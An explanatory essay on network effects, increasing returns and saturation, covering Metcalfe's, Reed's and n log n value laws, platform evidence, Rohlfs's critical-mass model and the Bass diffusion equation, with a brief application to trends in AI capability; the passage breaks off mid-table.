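# Network effects, increasing returns and saturation, and what they imply for the growth of AI capabilities

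## The basic ideas: network effects, increasing returns and saturation

A network effect exists when each user of a product or practice gains more from it as the number of other users grows. Telephones, languages, payment cards and computer operating systems all have network effects. Theodore Vail, who ran the Bell telephone company in the early twentieth century, observed that a telephone on its own is useless and that its value "increases with the number of connections" (quoted by the Richmond Fed).

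Network effects can create a feedback loop, in which more users make a product more attractive and a more attractive product draws in more users. Similar loops involve production experience, scientific knowledge and data. Economists and AI researchers now disagree about whether AI development also forms such a loop, as AI systems take over part of the work of building their successors. Growth from a loop can speed up, hold steady or fade, depending on how strongly the accumulating quantity, such as users or knowledge, affects its own rate of increase. A little algebra can define that strength exactly.

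### Direct and indirect network effects

*Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) gives the standard account of direct and indirect network effects. In a direct network effect, the benefit comes from the other users themselves. A telephone, for example, is worth having because of the households and businesses its owner can call. In an indirect effect, the benefit comes through a second product. A person buying a personal computer in 1985 benefited from other people owning the same machine mainly because software firms wrote more programs for popular machines.

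Network effects can be direct or indirect, and a single computer can show both. People who use the same word processor can exchange files, which Varian counts as a direct effect in *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure*. The effect is indirect for the operating system, which attracts users through the range of applications that run on it.

Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, defines a direct network effect as one in which adoption by others raises both each user's payoff and the incentive to adopt. The incentive condition is needed for adoption to lead to further adoption, because a benefit that outsiders could enjoy without joining would give them no reason to join.

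The boundaries of a network depend on which products work together. Katz and Shapiro give the example of stereo records, which played on any brand of phonograph, so one brand's popularity didn't affect the supply of records. Each quadraphonic (four-channel) record, however, worked on only one type of player, so each type had its own network. Any formula about network effects should therefore count everyone who uses compatible products, and one firm's customer count may be a poor estimate of that number.

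### Fixed costs and learning by doing

Increasing returns is a broader idea than network effects. In the strict sense, returns increase when output or value grows more than proportionally with inputs or size. Farming usually has diminishing returns instead. *Increasing Returns and the New World of Business* (Arthur, 1996) gives the example of a coffee plantation that expands onto less and less suitable land until its returns diminish. Arthur uses "increasing returns" more loosely, for any tendency of whatever is ahead to get further ahead. Network effects can produce that tendency, and so can two features of production that don't depend on users benefiting from one another.

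One source of increasing returns is a large fixed cost. In Arthur's figures, the first disk of Microsoft Windows cost the company $50 million, and every later disk cost $3. Averaged over a million copies, the cost is about $53 each, and over a hundred million it is about $3.50. Further sales barely lower the average, because each additional disk still costs $3. Varian compares these supply-side economies of scale, which lower the average cost of a unit, with network effects, which raise the average revenue from it. He calls network effects demand-side economies of scale.

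A simple test to distinguish the two is whether an existing user is better off when a stranger joins, if the price and the product stay the same. A telephone subscriber is better off, but someone who does their accounts alone on a home computer probably isn't, even though the stranger's purchase helps the software firm cover its costs.

The other feature is learning by doing, in which the cost of making each unit falls as the maker gains experience, unlike Windows disks, where the millionth cost as much to make as the second. Aircraft are the classic case. Geanakoplos recounts in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics* that in 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow drew on a finding by the engineer T. P. Wright that the labour needed to build the Nth airframe falls in proportion to N^(−1/3). By this rule, the eighth airframe takes half as much labour as the first, and the sixty-fourth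 takes a quarter.

The exponent in Wright's rule is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 per cent change in another. Here it is −1/3, so when the number of airframes built rises by 1 per cent, from 100 to 101, the labour needed for the latest one falls by about a third of 1 per cent.

N in that rule is a stock, a quantity that accumulates over time, in this case all the airframes that the plant has ever built. Airframes per month would be a flow. Stocks and flows usually rise together, which makes it hard to tell which of them lowers costs. In peacetime data, low prices also raise sales, so cause runs in both directions. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, avoided both problems by studying American production in the Second World War, when battlefield needs drove output up and then sharply down. At Ford, output of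 the M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped steeply by the following spring. The hours of labour per car kept falling more or less continuously, as one would expect if they depend on the stock of experience rather than the rate of production.

Lafond and colleagues attribute roughly half of the average fall in wartime costs to experience, and the other half to a trend over time that did not depend on how much was produced. The effect of experience varied widely between products. They also cite an earlier study of Boeing's Seattle bomber plant, where productivity stopped rising once production slowed, but they do not find that pattern across their own data.

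### How a stock feeds its own growth

Write A for a stock and dA/dt for the amount by which it rises per unit of time. A very simple rule covers a wide range of loops:

dA/dt = kA^r

The exponent r is the feedback strength, the elasticity of the stock's rate of increase with respect to the stock. The constant k stands for everything outside the loop, such as human labour or investors' money. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(r−1). If r is below 1, this rate falls as the stock grows. If r equals 1, it stays at k, so growth is exponential. If r is above 1, it rises as the stock grows.

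The differences add up quickly. The table starts each stock at A = 1 with a growth rate of 10 per cent a year.

| Feedback strength r | Growth rate at A = 4 | Growth rate at A = 16 | Years to reach 4 | Years to reach 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 2.5% | 20 | 60 |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 13.9 | 27.7 |
| 1.5 | 20% | 40% | 10 | 15 |

With r at 1.5, the stock would become infinite after 20 years. No real stock does that, so a feedback strength above 1 can only hold temporarily. With r at 0.5, the stock still grows without limit, and the amount added each year keeps increasing, but the percentage growth rate falls.

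"Acceleration" is therefore ambiguous, since the amount added each year can rise while the percentage growth rate falls. Self-sustaining acceleration means that the percentage growth rate rises while k stays constant. A rising growth rate alone is weak evidence for it, because investors may be putting in more money, which raises k and leaves r unchanged.

One can often find r by multiplying the elasticities around the loop. Suppose that the price of an aircraft is proportional to the labour that goes into it, and that a 1 per cent cut in price raises yearly sales by e per cent. One per cent more experience then lowers the price by a third of 1 per cent, which raises sales by e/3 per cent. Yearly sales are the yearly addition to experience, so r = e/3. Experience accumulates at an accelerating percentage rate only if e is above 3. If e is below 3, percentage growth slows despite the steep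 learning curve. If only half of Wright's exponent reflects experience, as the wartime average suggests it might, e has to be above 6 for growth to accelerate.

By the same reasoning, increasing returns in value do not imply that growth will accelerate in percentage terms, though the two are often confused. Suppose a network's total value is n², where n is the number of users, as in Metcalfe's law, a disputed formula. Doubling the users quadruples the value, so returns increase. But if the number of users grows by 10 per cent a year, value grows by 21 per cent every year, a constant rate. If the network instead gains a constant million users a year, the percentage growth rates of users and value both fall towards zero.

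How a network grows depends on how its value affects the number of people who join, which the formula n² doesn't specify. If yearly sign-ups are proportional to the value each user gets from the network (n²/n, or n), then r is 1 and growth is exponential. If sign-ups are proportional to the total value, n², then r is 2. If they depend only on a fixed advertising budget, r is 0 and the network grows linearly.

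### Ceilings and the logistic curve

The simplest way to add a limit to exponential growth is to put in a ceiling, K:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

The solution is the S-shaped logistic curve. Its growth rate, k(1 − A/K), falls linearly as the stock A rises towards the ceiling K. At 1 per cent of the ceiling, the stock grows at 99 per cent of its unhindered rate k, and at half the ceiling it grows at 50 per cent of k. The amount added per year is greatest at this halfway mark, called the inflection point, and falls afterwards.

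While A is small compared with K, the term in brackets is very close to 1, so the curve is practically exponential. If a stock starts at 1 and has a ceiling of 100, logistic growth will have taken it to 7.5 by the time pure exponential growth would have taken it to 8. With a ceiling of 1,000, it will have reached 7.9. Ordinary measurement error would be larger than these differences, so early data contain almost no information about where the ceiling is, or whether there is one.

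AI researchers have run into this difficulty. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take skilled humans and estimates the length of task each system can complete half of the time. It found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to the 15 leading models in METR's data and obtained an inflection point in June 2025, already in the past. Their curve lies closer to the data than METR's exponential does, but the comparison is loose because the logistic has an extra parameter and they fitted it to the task lengths themselves, whereas METR fitted the logarithms. They claim only that data alone cannot rule out either shape.

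The inflection point of their curve lies at half its ceiling, so the curve left room for task lengths only to double from their mid-2025 level. METR kept adding models to its chart until May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which is otherwise critical of the chart, describes the plotted trend as exponential. This is hard to reconcile with a ceiling so close, but it has little bearing on whether there is a much higher one.

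Ge and colleagues also prove that the product of several logistic curves, which take off at evenly spaced times, grows roughly exponentially, at a gradually declining rate, until the final curve flattens. This result does not depend on where METR's latest point falls. A long exponential record may therefore come from a series of separate technologies that each levelled off, in which case growth continues only as long as somebody finds the next one.

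### Kinds of saturation

People say that a market or a technology has "saturated" when they may mean any of several things, with different causes.

Adoption saturates when everyone who would gain from joining at the current price has joined, as when every household that wants a telephone line at that price has one. Varian's demand curve for a network product shows how this happens. Willingness to pay rises at first as the network grows, then falls as sellers reach the people who value the product least. A price cut can restart growth.

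Saturation of benefit is harder to see from outside, because users or data keep arriving while adding little or nothing to value. For example, a telephone network might gain a million subscribers in towns you will never call. In Katz and Shapiro's model, the benefit to one user is v(y), where y is the size that people expect the network to reach. They assume that v always rises with y, but that each further user adds less than the one before, with the addition shrinking towards zero. Under this assumption, v can still grow without limit, as a logarithm does.

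Growth is saturating when the feedback strength is below 1, so that the stock keeps growing but its percentage growth rate declines. For example, a factory with constant output may take one year to double its accumulated experience, then two years, then four. Logistic growth is saturating from the beginning, though nobody could tell at first because its feedback strength starts so close to 1. The feedback strength is 0.99 at a hundredth of the ceiling, 0.89 at a tenth and zero at half.

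## How the value of a network changes with its size

Whether a network's benefits saturate, and at what size, depends on how its value changes with its number of users. Four formulas for this relationship are in common use. When a network grows from a thousand users to a million, one formula implies that each user's benefit stays the same, while another implies that it rises by a factor with more than 300,000 digits.

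### Four laws and their assumptions

Under Sarnoff's law, the value of a broadcast network is proportional to the size of its audience, n. The law is named after David Sarnoff, who ran the American radio and television company RCA. Viewers come for the programme, so each new viewer adds the same amount to the network's total value. The network's value to existing viewers doesn't change, so a network that follows Sarnoff's law has no network effect.

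Under Metcalfe's law, the value of a network with n members is proportional to n². The law comes from a slide that Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of the Ethernet standard for connecting computers, made around 1980 to persuade customers to try networks large enough to be useful. Each member can connect to n − 1 others, which gives n(n − 1) possible connections, or nearly n² when n is large. Treating value as proportional to this count assumes that all the connections are equally valuable. In *Metcalfe's Law is Wrong*, Briscoe, Odlyzko and Tilly (2006) call this assumption the big "if".

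The computer scientist David Reed counted groups instead of pairs. Ten people can form 1,013 different groups of two or more, twenty people can form over a million, and n people can form 2ⁿ − n − 1. If every possible group has some value, however small, the total value of the network eventually grows like 2ⁿ, which is known as Reed's law. But someone who can keep up with only ten groups gains nothing from the rest. If everyone has a similar limit, the value of group membership can't grow much faster than n. Taken literally, Reed's law also implies that a network of 1,010 people is about a thousand times as valuable as a network of 1,000, and no known network behaves like that.

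Odlyzko and Tilly (2005) made the fourth proposal, that the value of a general communication network grows as n log n. This is faster than Sarnoff's linear growth but much slower than Metcalfe's n². They thought the gap between n log n and n² helped to explain why so many internet and telecom companies failed after the boom of the late 1990s.

### Where n log n comes from

Briscoe and colleagues replace equal value with Zipf's law, a regularity in which the second item in a ranked list is half as large as the first, the third is a third as large, and so on. The frequencies of words in a language roughly follow it. So, they say, do the people in an e-mail inbox, ranked by how many messages each has sent. If the top correspondent has a value of 1, the next contributes 1/2 and the one after that 1/3, and a user in a network of n members gets

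1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1) ≈ ln n + 0.58

The logarithm appears because each doubling of the list adds the same amount of value. The contacts ranked 501 to 1,000 are together worth about 0.69, and so are the half a million contacts ranked 500,001 to 1,000,000. Since all n members benefit in the same way, the network's total value is about n ln n.

Each user's benefit is then 7.5 in a network of a thousand and 14.4 in a network of a million, so it less than doubles when membership grows a thousandfold.

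| Law | Total value | Benefit per user | Growth in benefit per user, from 1,000 to 1,000,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarnoff | n | constant | none |
| Briscoe, Odlyzko and Tilly | n log n | ln n + 0.58 | 1.9 times |
| Metcalfe | n² | n − 1 | about 1,000 times |
| Reed | 2ⁿ | 2ⁿ/n | a factor with over 300,000 digits |

A network's growth depends heavily on which law its value follows. If yearly sign-ups are proportional to total value, the feedback strength is 2 under Metcalfe's law, but if value follows n log n, it is only 1.13 at a thousand users and 1.07 at a million. Under n log n, the percentage growth rate would still rise, but it would not quite double while the network grew a thousandfold.

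The result depends heavily on how quickly the value of contacts falls with rank. Suppose the contact at rank k is worth 1/kˢ. If s is 0, all contacts are equal and Metcalfe's law follows. If s is 0.5, each user's benefit is about 62 at a thousand users and 2,000 at a million, a 32-fold increase. If s is 2, the benefit is 1.644 at a thousand and 1.645 at a million. It is nearly saturated at a few dozen members, after which total value grows in proportion to n, as in Sarnoff's law. Zipf's law, where s is exactly 1, is the borderline between benefits that grow without limit and benefits that level off. Message counts in an inbox are weak evidence for such a precise value of s, partly because the most frequent sender may be a shop rather than a contact the user values.

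The n log n derivation also assumes that a user's best contacts are already on the network, however small it is. Suppose instead that a million people value one another according to Zipf's law and join in random order. When a thousand have joined, each can expect to find one in a thousand of their contacts there, worth about 0.014 in total, compared with 7.5 under the derivation's assumption. Each user's expected benefit now grows in proportion to membership, so total value grows as n². Metcalfe's law therefore holds as long as the average value of a connection stays constant as the network grows, even if individual connections differ greatly in value. The n log n law fits networks that people join in clusters, with those who matter most to each other joining first.

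Metcalfe (2006) defended his law in *Metcalfe's Law Recurses Down the Long Tail of Social Networks*, writing that it applied mostly to smaller networks approaching critical mass, the size beyond which a network grows by itself. He allowed that the value per connection, A in the formula V = An², might start to fall once a network became large. If A falls in proportion to (ln n)/n, his formula becomes n log n, so he and the proponents of n log n disagree mainly about when the fall begins. He also pointed out that nobody, himself included, had fitted either curve to real data.

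Briscoe and colleagues had another argument, which did not need data on value. When networks of m and n members connect to each other, m people each gain n possible contacts and n people each gain m. Under Metcalfe's law both sides gain the same amount, mn, so any two networks ought to interconnect regardless of size. In practice interconnection has been controversial. Under n log n the smaller network gains more. If a network of a million connects to one of 10,000, the larger one's members gain about 10,000 units in total and the smaller one's about 46,000, so the larger network has reason to ask for payment. Van Hove (2014) considers this argument flawed, though he takes no side on which law is right. One problem is that even if both networks would gain equally from connecting, the larger one may do better by staying closed and waiting for the smaller one's members to switch.

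### Fitting the laws to Facebook and Tencent

Metcalfe (2013), in *Metcalfe's Law after 40 Years of Ethernet*, used Facebook's yearly revenue as a proxy for its network's value and compared it with the square of the number of monthly users from 2004 to 2013. Van Hove (2016), in *Testing Metcalfe's Law*, describes the method as very simple. Metcalfe plotted the revenue and used a slider to adjust the constant A until he had "a pretty good visual fit". A good fit by eye doesn't show whether n log n would have fitted worse.

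Madureira and colleagues ran an independent test the same year, using patterns of internet use in Europe. They found that value grew as n² in small networks and as n log n in large ones. Van Hove notes that they treat n log n as an extension of Metcalfe's law to large networks rather than as a rival to it.

*Tencent and Facebook Data Validate Metcalfe's Law* (Zhang, Liu and Xu, 2015) compared all four laws using about ten years of data on Facebook and on Tencent, the Chinese company that runs the messaging services QQ and WeChat. The comparison used least squares, a standard way to find the curve with the smallest errors. Metcalfe's law fitted both companies much better than the other three. But Zhang and colleagues found that costs had also grown with the square of the number of users, so it was unclear how much of the rising revenue was a gain from size.

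The fit worsened when *Facebook and Tencent Data Fit a Cube Law Better than Metcalfe's Law* (Zhang and Xu, 2023) added the following years, in which Facebook's monthly users grew from 1.23 billion to 2.80 billion and its revenue from $7.87 billion to $85.97 billion. Zhang and Xu left out Reed's law and tried higher powers of n instead. The table gives each formula's typical error as a percentage of the range of the revenue data.

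| Formula | Facebook, 2004–2020 | Tencent, 2003–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| n | 14.84% | 16.85% |
| n log n | 14.32% | 16.43% |
| n² | 5.65% | 10.91% |
| n³ | 2.55% | 8.48% |
| n⁴ | 6.79% | 7.73% |

Zhang and Xu suggest that a large network's value depends on its groups as well as its pairs, so the true law should lie somewhere between n² and Reed's 2ⁿ. Their own figures support a simpler explanation, that the companies learned to earn more from each user. No law in which value rises with n can explain why Tencent's revenue rose by 19 per cent in 2019 while its users fell from 1.91 to 1.89 billion. When Zhang and Xu left out revenue unrelated to Tencent's social network, such as its financial services, the cube fitted better than the fourth power. If size alone drove revenue in the way Metcalfe proposed, the constant A in his law would also have stayed roughly the same, but its best-fitting value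 for Facebook is 5.0 × 10⁻⁹ dollars for the years up to 2013 and 10.1 × 10⁻⁹ for the years up to 2020.

Two quantities that both rise over time can fit a power law perfectly even if they are unrelated. A company's users might increase by 10 per cent a year while its revenue increases by 33.1 per cent a year because its salespeople keep getting better at selling advertisements. Since 1.1³ is 1.331, its revenue would be exactly proportional to the cube of its number of users, even though no user benefits from the presence of others.

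Revenue is also a poor measure of the value users get. Advertising brought in 97.9 per cent of Facebook's revenue in 2020, so the fits describe what advertisers paid. A message between two friends may be worth a lot to them and earn the company nothing, while an extra advertisement raises revenue and probably makes the page slightly worse.

Van Hove (2016), in *Metcalfe's Law and Network Quality*, tried to deal with part of this problem. He argued that a network's value might depend on the quality and variety of its services as well as its size, and he used cost per user as a measure of quality. With this correction, Metcalfe's law fit better than the other three by an even wider margin. But when Zhang and Xu applied the same correction to six-year stretches of the longer data, some of the coefficients in the formulas with n, n log n and n² came out negative, which would mean that more users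 or better service reduced revenue. This is probably because a handful of yearly figures cannot separate the effects of size and quality when both rise together.

Comparisons between different kinds of company are a little more informative. *Networks, Revenues and Enterprise Value* reports that Metcalfe's law fits Facebook best and Sarnoff's law fits Netflix. This is to be expected if the mechanism matters, because Netflix subscribers have little to do with one another. For LinkedIn, Zhang and Xu found that n log n fitted best in earlier periods and n² in more recent ones. *Network Effects in Facebook*, which covers 2011 to 2017, reports that value per user rose by more than Metcalfe's law implies, which is in line with the cube result and open to the same doubts. None of these studies rules out that most users' benefits levelled off years ago while the companies' revenue kept rising.

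### Why extra users can add less, or do harm

The benefits of adding users saturate quickly if users contribute things to share and there are only so many different things to contribute. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Confronting the Limits of Networks* gives the example of Napster, the music-sharing service, which had about 5 million users in early 2000. New users had little to add by then, because even songs that had sold only a few thousand copies were probably on the network already.

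A rough calculation supports this. A record that sold 3,000 copies in a country of 300 million has one owner per 100,000 people. If owners are as likely as anyone else to join and to share, a network of 100,000 users has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of them. With half a million users the chance is 99 per cent, and with 5 million there should be about fifty copies. Growing from half a million users to 5 million therefore makes the record easier to download but barely raises the chance that it is available at all.

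The value of a communication network to each user is limited by the number of people they know. Most people send instant messages to a few relatives, friends and colleagues, and once those people have joined, additional users add little value. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, the American phone company MCI used this clustering in its Friends & Family programme, which rewarded customers for signing up the people they called most often.

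Larger networks also take more searching. Stanton and Thomas (2025), in *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms*, studied an online market for short-term work and found that the average buyer considers only 18 workers before deciding whom to hire. Early applicants are the most likely to be considered. Suppose that applicants' suitability is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that the buyer looks at 18 at random. The best of the 18 will score about 95 on average, whether 100 people applied or 10,000. Reading all 100 applications would raise that to about 99 but take more than five times the effort. Once there are more than 18 applicants, a larger pool helps such a buyer only if the platform can put better candidates at the top of the list.

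A larger network is worse than a smaller one only if its users burden each other. Some send spam or defraud other members, and well-meaning people can fill a discussion group with more messages than anyone can follow. A dating site may have so many members that sorting through the possible matches becomes a chore. The Richmond Fed calls this congestion, and adds that a network can become "polluted" when the quality of each additional user declines. In *On the refutation of Metcalfe's law*, a referee of the article by Briscoe and colleagues objected mainly that the value of many networks starts to fall at some size, because the burden of dealing with noise and too many serious messages overtakes the benefit.

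A small change to n log n shows how this might work. Let every member cost every other member 0.001 units, say in time spent on unwanted messages. Total value is then

V = n ln n − 0.001n²

and the benefit per member is ln n − 0.001n. The benefit per member peaks at exactly 1,000 members, where it is 5.9. Total value goes on rising until there are about 4,730 members, at which point each gets only 3.7. In between, a newcomer gains more than everyone else together loses, so the total rises while every existing member becomes worse off.

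The best size therefore depends on who is choosing. Existing members would stop admitting people at 1,000 members, and an owner whose income was proportional to total value would stop at 4,730. If nobody controls entry and outsiders have no better alternative, people will keep joining until the benefit per member, and therefore the network's total value, falls to zero at about 9,100 members.

The peak moves if the costs change. If a good spam filter cuts the cost from 0.001 to 0.0001, the benefit per member peaks at 10,000 members and total value at about 60,000. A network that seems to have outgrown its best size may therefore only need better tools. Google made the web more valuable by making it easier to search, and eBay kept dividing its listings into narrower categories so that stamp buyers didn't have to look through cars. Moderators can reject or remove members, which slows growth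 and delays the point at which crowding becomes a nuisance.

### Evidence from platforms

Measuring a network effect properly would require changing the number of users many times while keeping everything else the same, which few companies would allow. The best studies come close by comparing separate networks or by using a sudden change in one network's size.

Asvanund, Clay and colleagues (2002), in *An Empirical Analysis of Network Externalities in Peer-to-Peer Music-Sharing Networks*, compared the six most popular OpenNap networks, which varied in size, from December 2000 to April 2001. Programmers had built these networks by copying Napster's design, and each ran separately on central servers of limited capacity. The researchers recorded how many copies of 170 randomly chosen songs, from 17 genres, were available on each network, and how hard it was to log in, search and download.

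Each additional user brought less new content and caused more congestion than the one before. The diminishing gain in content is slightly surprising, because anyone who downloaded a song began to offer it to others by default, so the number of copies should have kept pace with the number of users. But users could switch sharing off, and economic theory predicts that this kind of free riding becomes more common as a group grows. Asvanund and colleagues cite an earlier study of Gnutella, another file-sharing network, in which 70 per cent of users supplied no search results and 1 per cent supplied half of them.

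They conclude that such a network may have a limited best size. More server capacity would relieve the congestion, but operators have little reason to pay for it when extra users add so little new content. The conclusion also depends on how people feel about waiting, which the paper treats inconsistently. Its equations assume that each extra minute of delay hurts at least as much as the one before, but according to the accompanying explanation, an extra minute matters less to someone who has already waited a hundred. If the explanation is right, a limited best size is no longer guaranteed, even if each extra user adds less new content and congestion rises.

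File-sharing networks got congested because servers and connections were scarce. In a market for services, the scarce resource might be the sellers' time. Cullen and Farronato (2021), in *Outsourcing Tasks Online*, examined this on TaskRabbit, where people hire others for domestic tasks. When demand doubled, sellers performed almost twice as many tasks. Prices hardly rose, and the chance that a request was filled fell only slightly, so the extra buyers did little harm to the others. The result also suggests that buyers gain little from additional sellers while the existing ones have time to spare, so the benefit of adding sellers may level off early. TaskRabbit's growth varied widely between cities. The relevant network for a domestic task is local, so a national count of users is a poor guide to the service in any one place.

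Netessine and Li (2020), in *Higher Market Thickness Reduces Matching Rate in Online Platforms*, studied a holiday rental website that took over listings from other platforms in a single move. The market grew abruptly for reasons unrelated to how well the site was doing, which helped them separate the effect of size from that of performance. After the takeover, the rate at which participants found a match fell. With more properties to choose from, a suitable one is more likely to exist but may be harder to find.

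A market can produce more matches even as its matching rate falls. If the market grows by half and the rate drops by a fifth, the number of matches rises by a fifth. The platform's owner may be pleased, even though each participant is less likely to find a match than before. The owner and the members in the worked example had the same conflict. The lower matching rate suggests that this market was already past the size at which its participants did best.

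A merger can show what happens when a network gains users but leaves them fewer platforms to choose from. In *Dog Eat Dog*, Farronato, Fong and Fradkin studied the largest American pet-sitting platform's purchase and closure of its biggest competitor. They had data from both platforms before and after the purchase and could identify the same people on each. The surviving platform suddenly had many more potential customers and sitters in places where the two had shared the market, but little changed where the buyer already had most of the business. By comparing these places before and after the merger, Farronato and colleagues could separate the effect of size from other changes in the pet-sitting business.

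The surviving platform benefited from its extra users and did not raise its prices, but consumers were on average not substantially better off with one platform than with two. Many users of the other platform chose not to switch, and those who had strongly preferred it lost out. Across the whole market, these losses offset the network effect.

The laws of network value differ sharply in how many departing members it takes to cancel the gain from a merger. Under Metcalfe's law, merging two networks of 10,000 people each doubles their combined value, and 59 per cent of the acquired network's members would have to leave before the gain disappeared. If value is n ln n, the merger adds only 7.5 per cent, and the gain is gone once 13 per cent have left. These percentages are only a rough guide to pet-sitting, which is a market rather than a network of contacts. But they show why a merger between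 two networks that are already large can leave users no better off, even when the network effect is real.

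## How adoption feeds on itself, and where it stops

Because a network's value depends on how many people join, the same service at the same price may settle at several different sizes, including zero. In *A Theory of Interdependent Demand for a Communications Service*, Rohlfs (1974), an economist at Bell Laboratories, worked out which sizes are possible. His main example was a video-calling service that did not yet exist.

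### The sizes at which a network can settle

In the simplest version of Rohlfs's model, a person's benefit is proportional to the share of the population that subscribes, and people differ only in how much they care. Suppose a person of type w would pay w for a service that everybody had, and wn for one that a share n of the population had, with w spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the keenest people are the ones who have joined, the least keen subscriber has w = 1 − n and will pay

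n(1 − n)

This has the same shape as Varian's demand curve. It rises from zero to a peak of 0.25 when half the population has joined, then falls back to zero.

At a price of 0.16, the least keen subscriber is just willing to pay when n is 0.2 or 0.8. The network can also stay at zero, because nobody will pay for a service that nobody else has.

Katz and Shapiro describe such resting points as fulfilled expectations. If everyone expects 80 per cent of people to subscribe, the service is worth its price to anyone with w of at least 0.2. That is 80 per cent of people, so the expectation is correct. If everyone expects 50 per cent, 68 per cent will want to join, so the expectation is wrong. Katz and Shapiro require expectations to be right in equilibrium but don't model how people form them.

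In Rohlfs's model, people decide whether to join or leave a network by looking at how many belong now, without predicting how many will belong later. The table follows two networks, one starting just below 20 per cent membership and the other just above, assuming everyone reconsiders once per round.

| Round | Share subscribing, starting at 19% | Share subscribing, starting at 21% |
|---|---|---|
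| 1 | 15.8% | 23.8% |
| 2 | 0% | 32.8% |
| 3 | 0% | 51.2% |
| 4 | 0% | 68.8% |
| 5 | 0% | 76.7% |
| 6 | 0% | 79.1% |

The resting point at 20 per cent is unstable and marks the critical mass. Adoption saturates at the stable resting point of 80 per cent. As the network grows, adoption follows an S-shaped curve, even though the model doesn't impose a ceiling. Growth slows because the people who have not yet joined are those who value the network least.

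If the network effect becomes twice as strong, the least keen subscriber will pay 2n(1 − n), and the resting points move to about 9 and 91 per cent. Both move by 11 percentage points, but this more than halves the critical mass and raises the ceiling by only a seventh. A stronger network effect therefore helps a network start far more than it helps it reach the last few people. Halving the price would do the same, since only the ratio of the price to the strength of the effect matters here.

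At any price above 0.25, the only resting point is zero. *Jeffrey Rohlfs' 1974 Model of Facebook* (Schmalensee, 2011) points out that this is odd, since three quarters of the population would pay more than 0.25 for a service that everybody had. But the other quarter would leave, making the service worth less to those who remained, so some of them would leave too, until nobody was left.

A small fall in cost can therefore turn an impossible network into one that half the population uses. Economides and Himmelberg (1994), in *Critical Mass and Network Evolution in Telecommunications*, predict this kind of sudden start and use "critical mass" for the smallest network that can exist at any price, which is 50 per cent in the example. They assume that buyers settle on the largest network the price allows. In Rohlfs's model a price cut isn't enough, because a network with no members is stable at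 every positive price, so somebody also has to get it started. Which assumption is better probably depends on the product. Schmalensee argues that people can respond to current membership when they can drop a service at will, but have to consider future membership when they buy something lasting, such as a fax machine.

Some network products have no critical mass. In Katz and Shapiro's model, buyers differ in what they would pay for the product on its own, and some would buy it even if nobody else did. If all brands are compatible, the model has just one equilibrium, in which some people buy the product. Economides and Himmelberg show that a critical mass exists if the product is worthless to a lone user, as a telephone is. It also exists if the first few users add a great deal of value, or if very many people are on the verge of buying the product for its own sake.

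### Getting past the critical mass

A seller can give the service away for a while, but Rohlfs warns that half measures are "worse than useless", because a network that stops short of critical mass shrinks back to nothing. It also matters who gets the free subscriptions. If the seller in the example gives them to the keenest 17 per cent of the population, nobody else will join, because at that size the service is worth 0.16 only to the keenest 6 per cent, who already have it. If the seller picks the 17 per cent at random, most of the keenest people don't yet have the service and will pay to join. They bring the network to 22 per cent, and it keeps growing. The free period must last until enough of the keener people have joined.

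The seller can instead start with a low price and raise it as the network grows. If the price is 0.2 times the share that subscribes, joining is worthwhile for everyone with w of at least 0.2, however small the network is, because the benefit and the price rise together. The network grows to 80 per cent, where the price reaches 0.16, and no one who has joined has a reason to leave along the way. Charging for each call has a similar effect automatically, since people with few contacts on the network make few calls and so pay little. Rohlfs notes, however, that it discourages people who would make many calls of little value to them.

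Either method may cause heavy early losses, and the seller cannot be sure that a viable network exists. The calculations also assume knowledge of how tastes vary across the population, which Schmalensee calls "extremely unrealistic".

A network is easier to start if people mostly want to reach others in a small group. Signing up 20 per cent of a country of 300 million means signing up 60 million people, but 20 per cent of a university of 10,000 is only 2,000. Rohlfs thinks the telephone got started largely through pairs of people who wanted to talk to each other, because it spread widely while it was still a private-line service. Schmalensee sees the same logic in Facebook's launch through universities.

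Separate groups also make a plateau harder to interpret. If ten groups have no interest in one another, each can be at its ceiling or at zero, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, stable combinations. If the groups are equally large, adoption of 40 per cent might mean that five have reached 80 per cent and the service never got started in the other five. Someone who saw only the total might conclude that the market was saturated.

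### Forecasting the ceiling from the early curve

The models so far say where adoption can stop but not how long it takes to get there. For that, marketing researchers often use an equation that Frank Bass proposed in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969):

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted. Those who haven't, 1 − F, adopt at a yearly rate of p on their own initiative, plus qF through the influence of earlier adopters. The rate of adoption peaks where its derivative with respect to F, q − p − 2qF, is zero, which gives

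F = (q − p)/2q and t = ln(q/p)/(p + q)

With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, yearly adoption rises from 3 per cent of the eventual total to a peak of 11 per cent after 6.2 years, when 46 per cent of eventual adopters have joined. But the feedback strength never exceeds 0.48, so the percentage growth rate falls from the start.

These values describe a fairly quick start. *Product Adoption and Diffusion* reports averages from 0.0007 to 0.03 for p and from 0.38 to 0.53 for q. With its averages for developed countries (p = 0.001 and q = 0.51), the peak comes after 12.2 years instead.

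Bass's article reports good predictions of the size and timing of the sales peak for eleven consumer durables, using historical data. But the equation has no critical mass, so adoption continues to the ceiling as long as p is above zero. *The Bass Model* defines this ceiling as the number of people who will eventually adopt. The equation therefore suits products that succeeded, and would not allow for a new video-calling service collapsing at 19 per cent. A high q also does not prove a network effect, because people may just be hearing about the product from their neighbours.

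As with the logistic curve, the ceiling is very hard to estimate early on. Write M for the ceiling and N for the number of adopters so far, so that F = N/M. The equation becomes

dN/dt = pM + (q − p)N − (q/M)N²

While N is small compared with M, the last term hardly matters. Early sales then reveal pM and q − p, but many different ceilings fit the same two values. In the table, pM is 3,000 a year and q − p is 0.35 for all three products.

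| Ceiling | p | q | Adopters after 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
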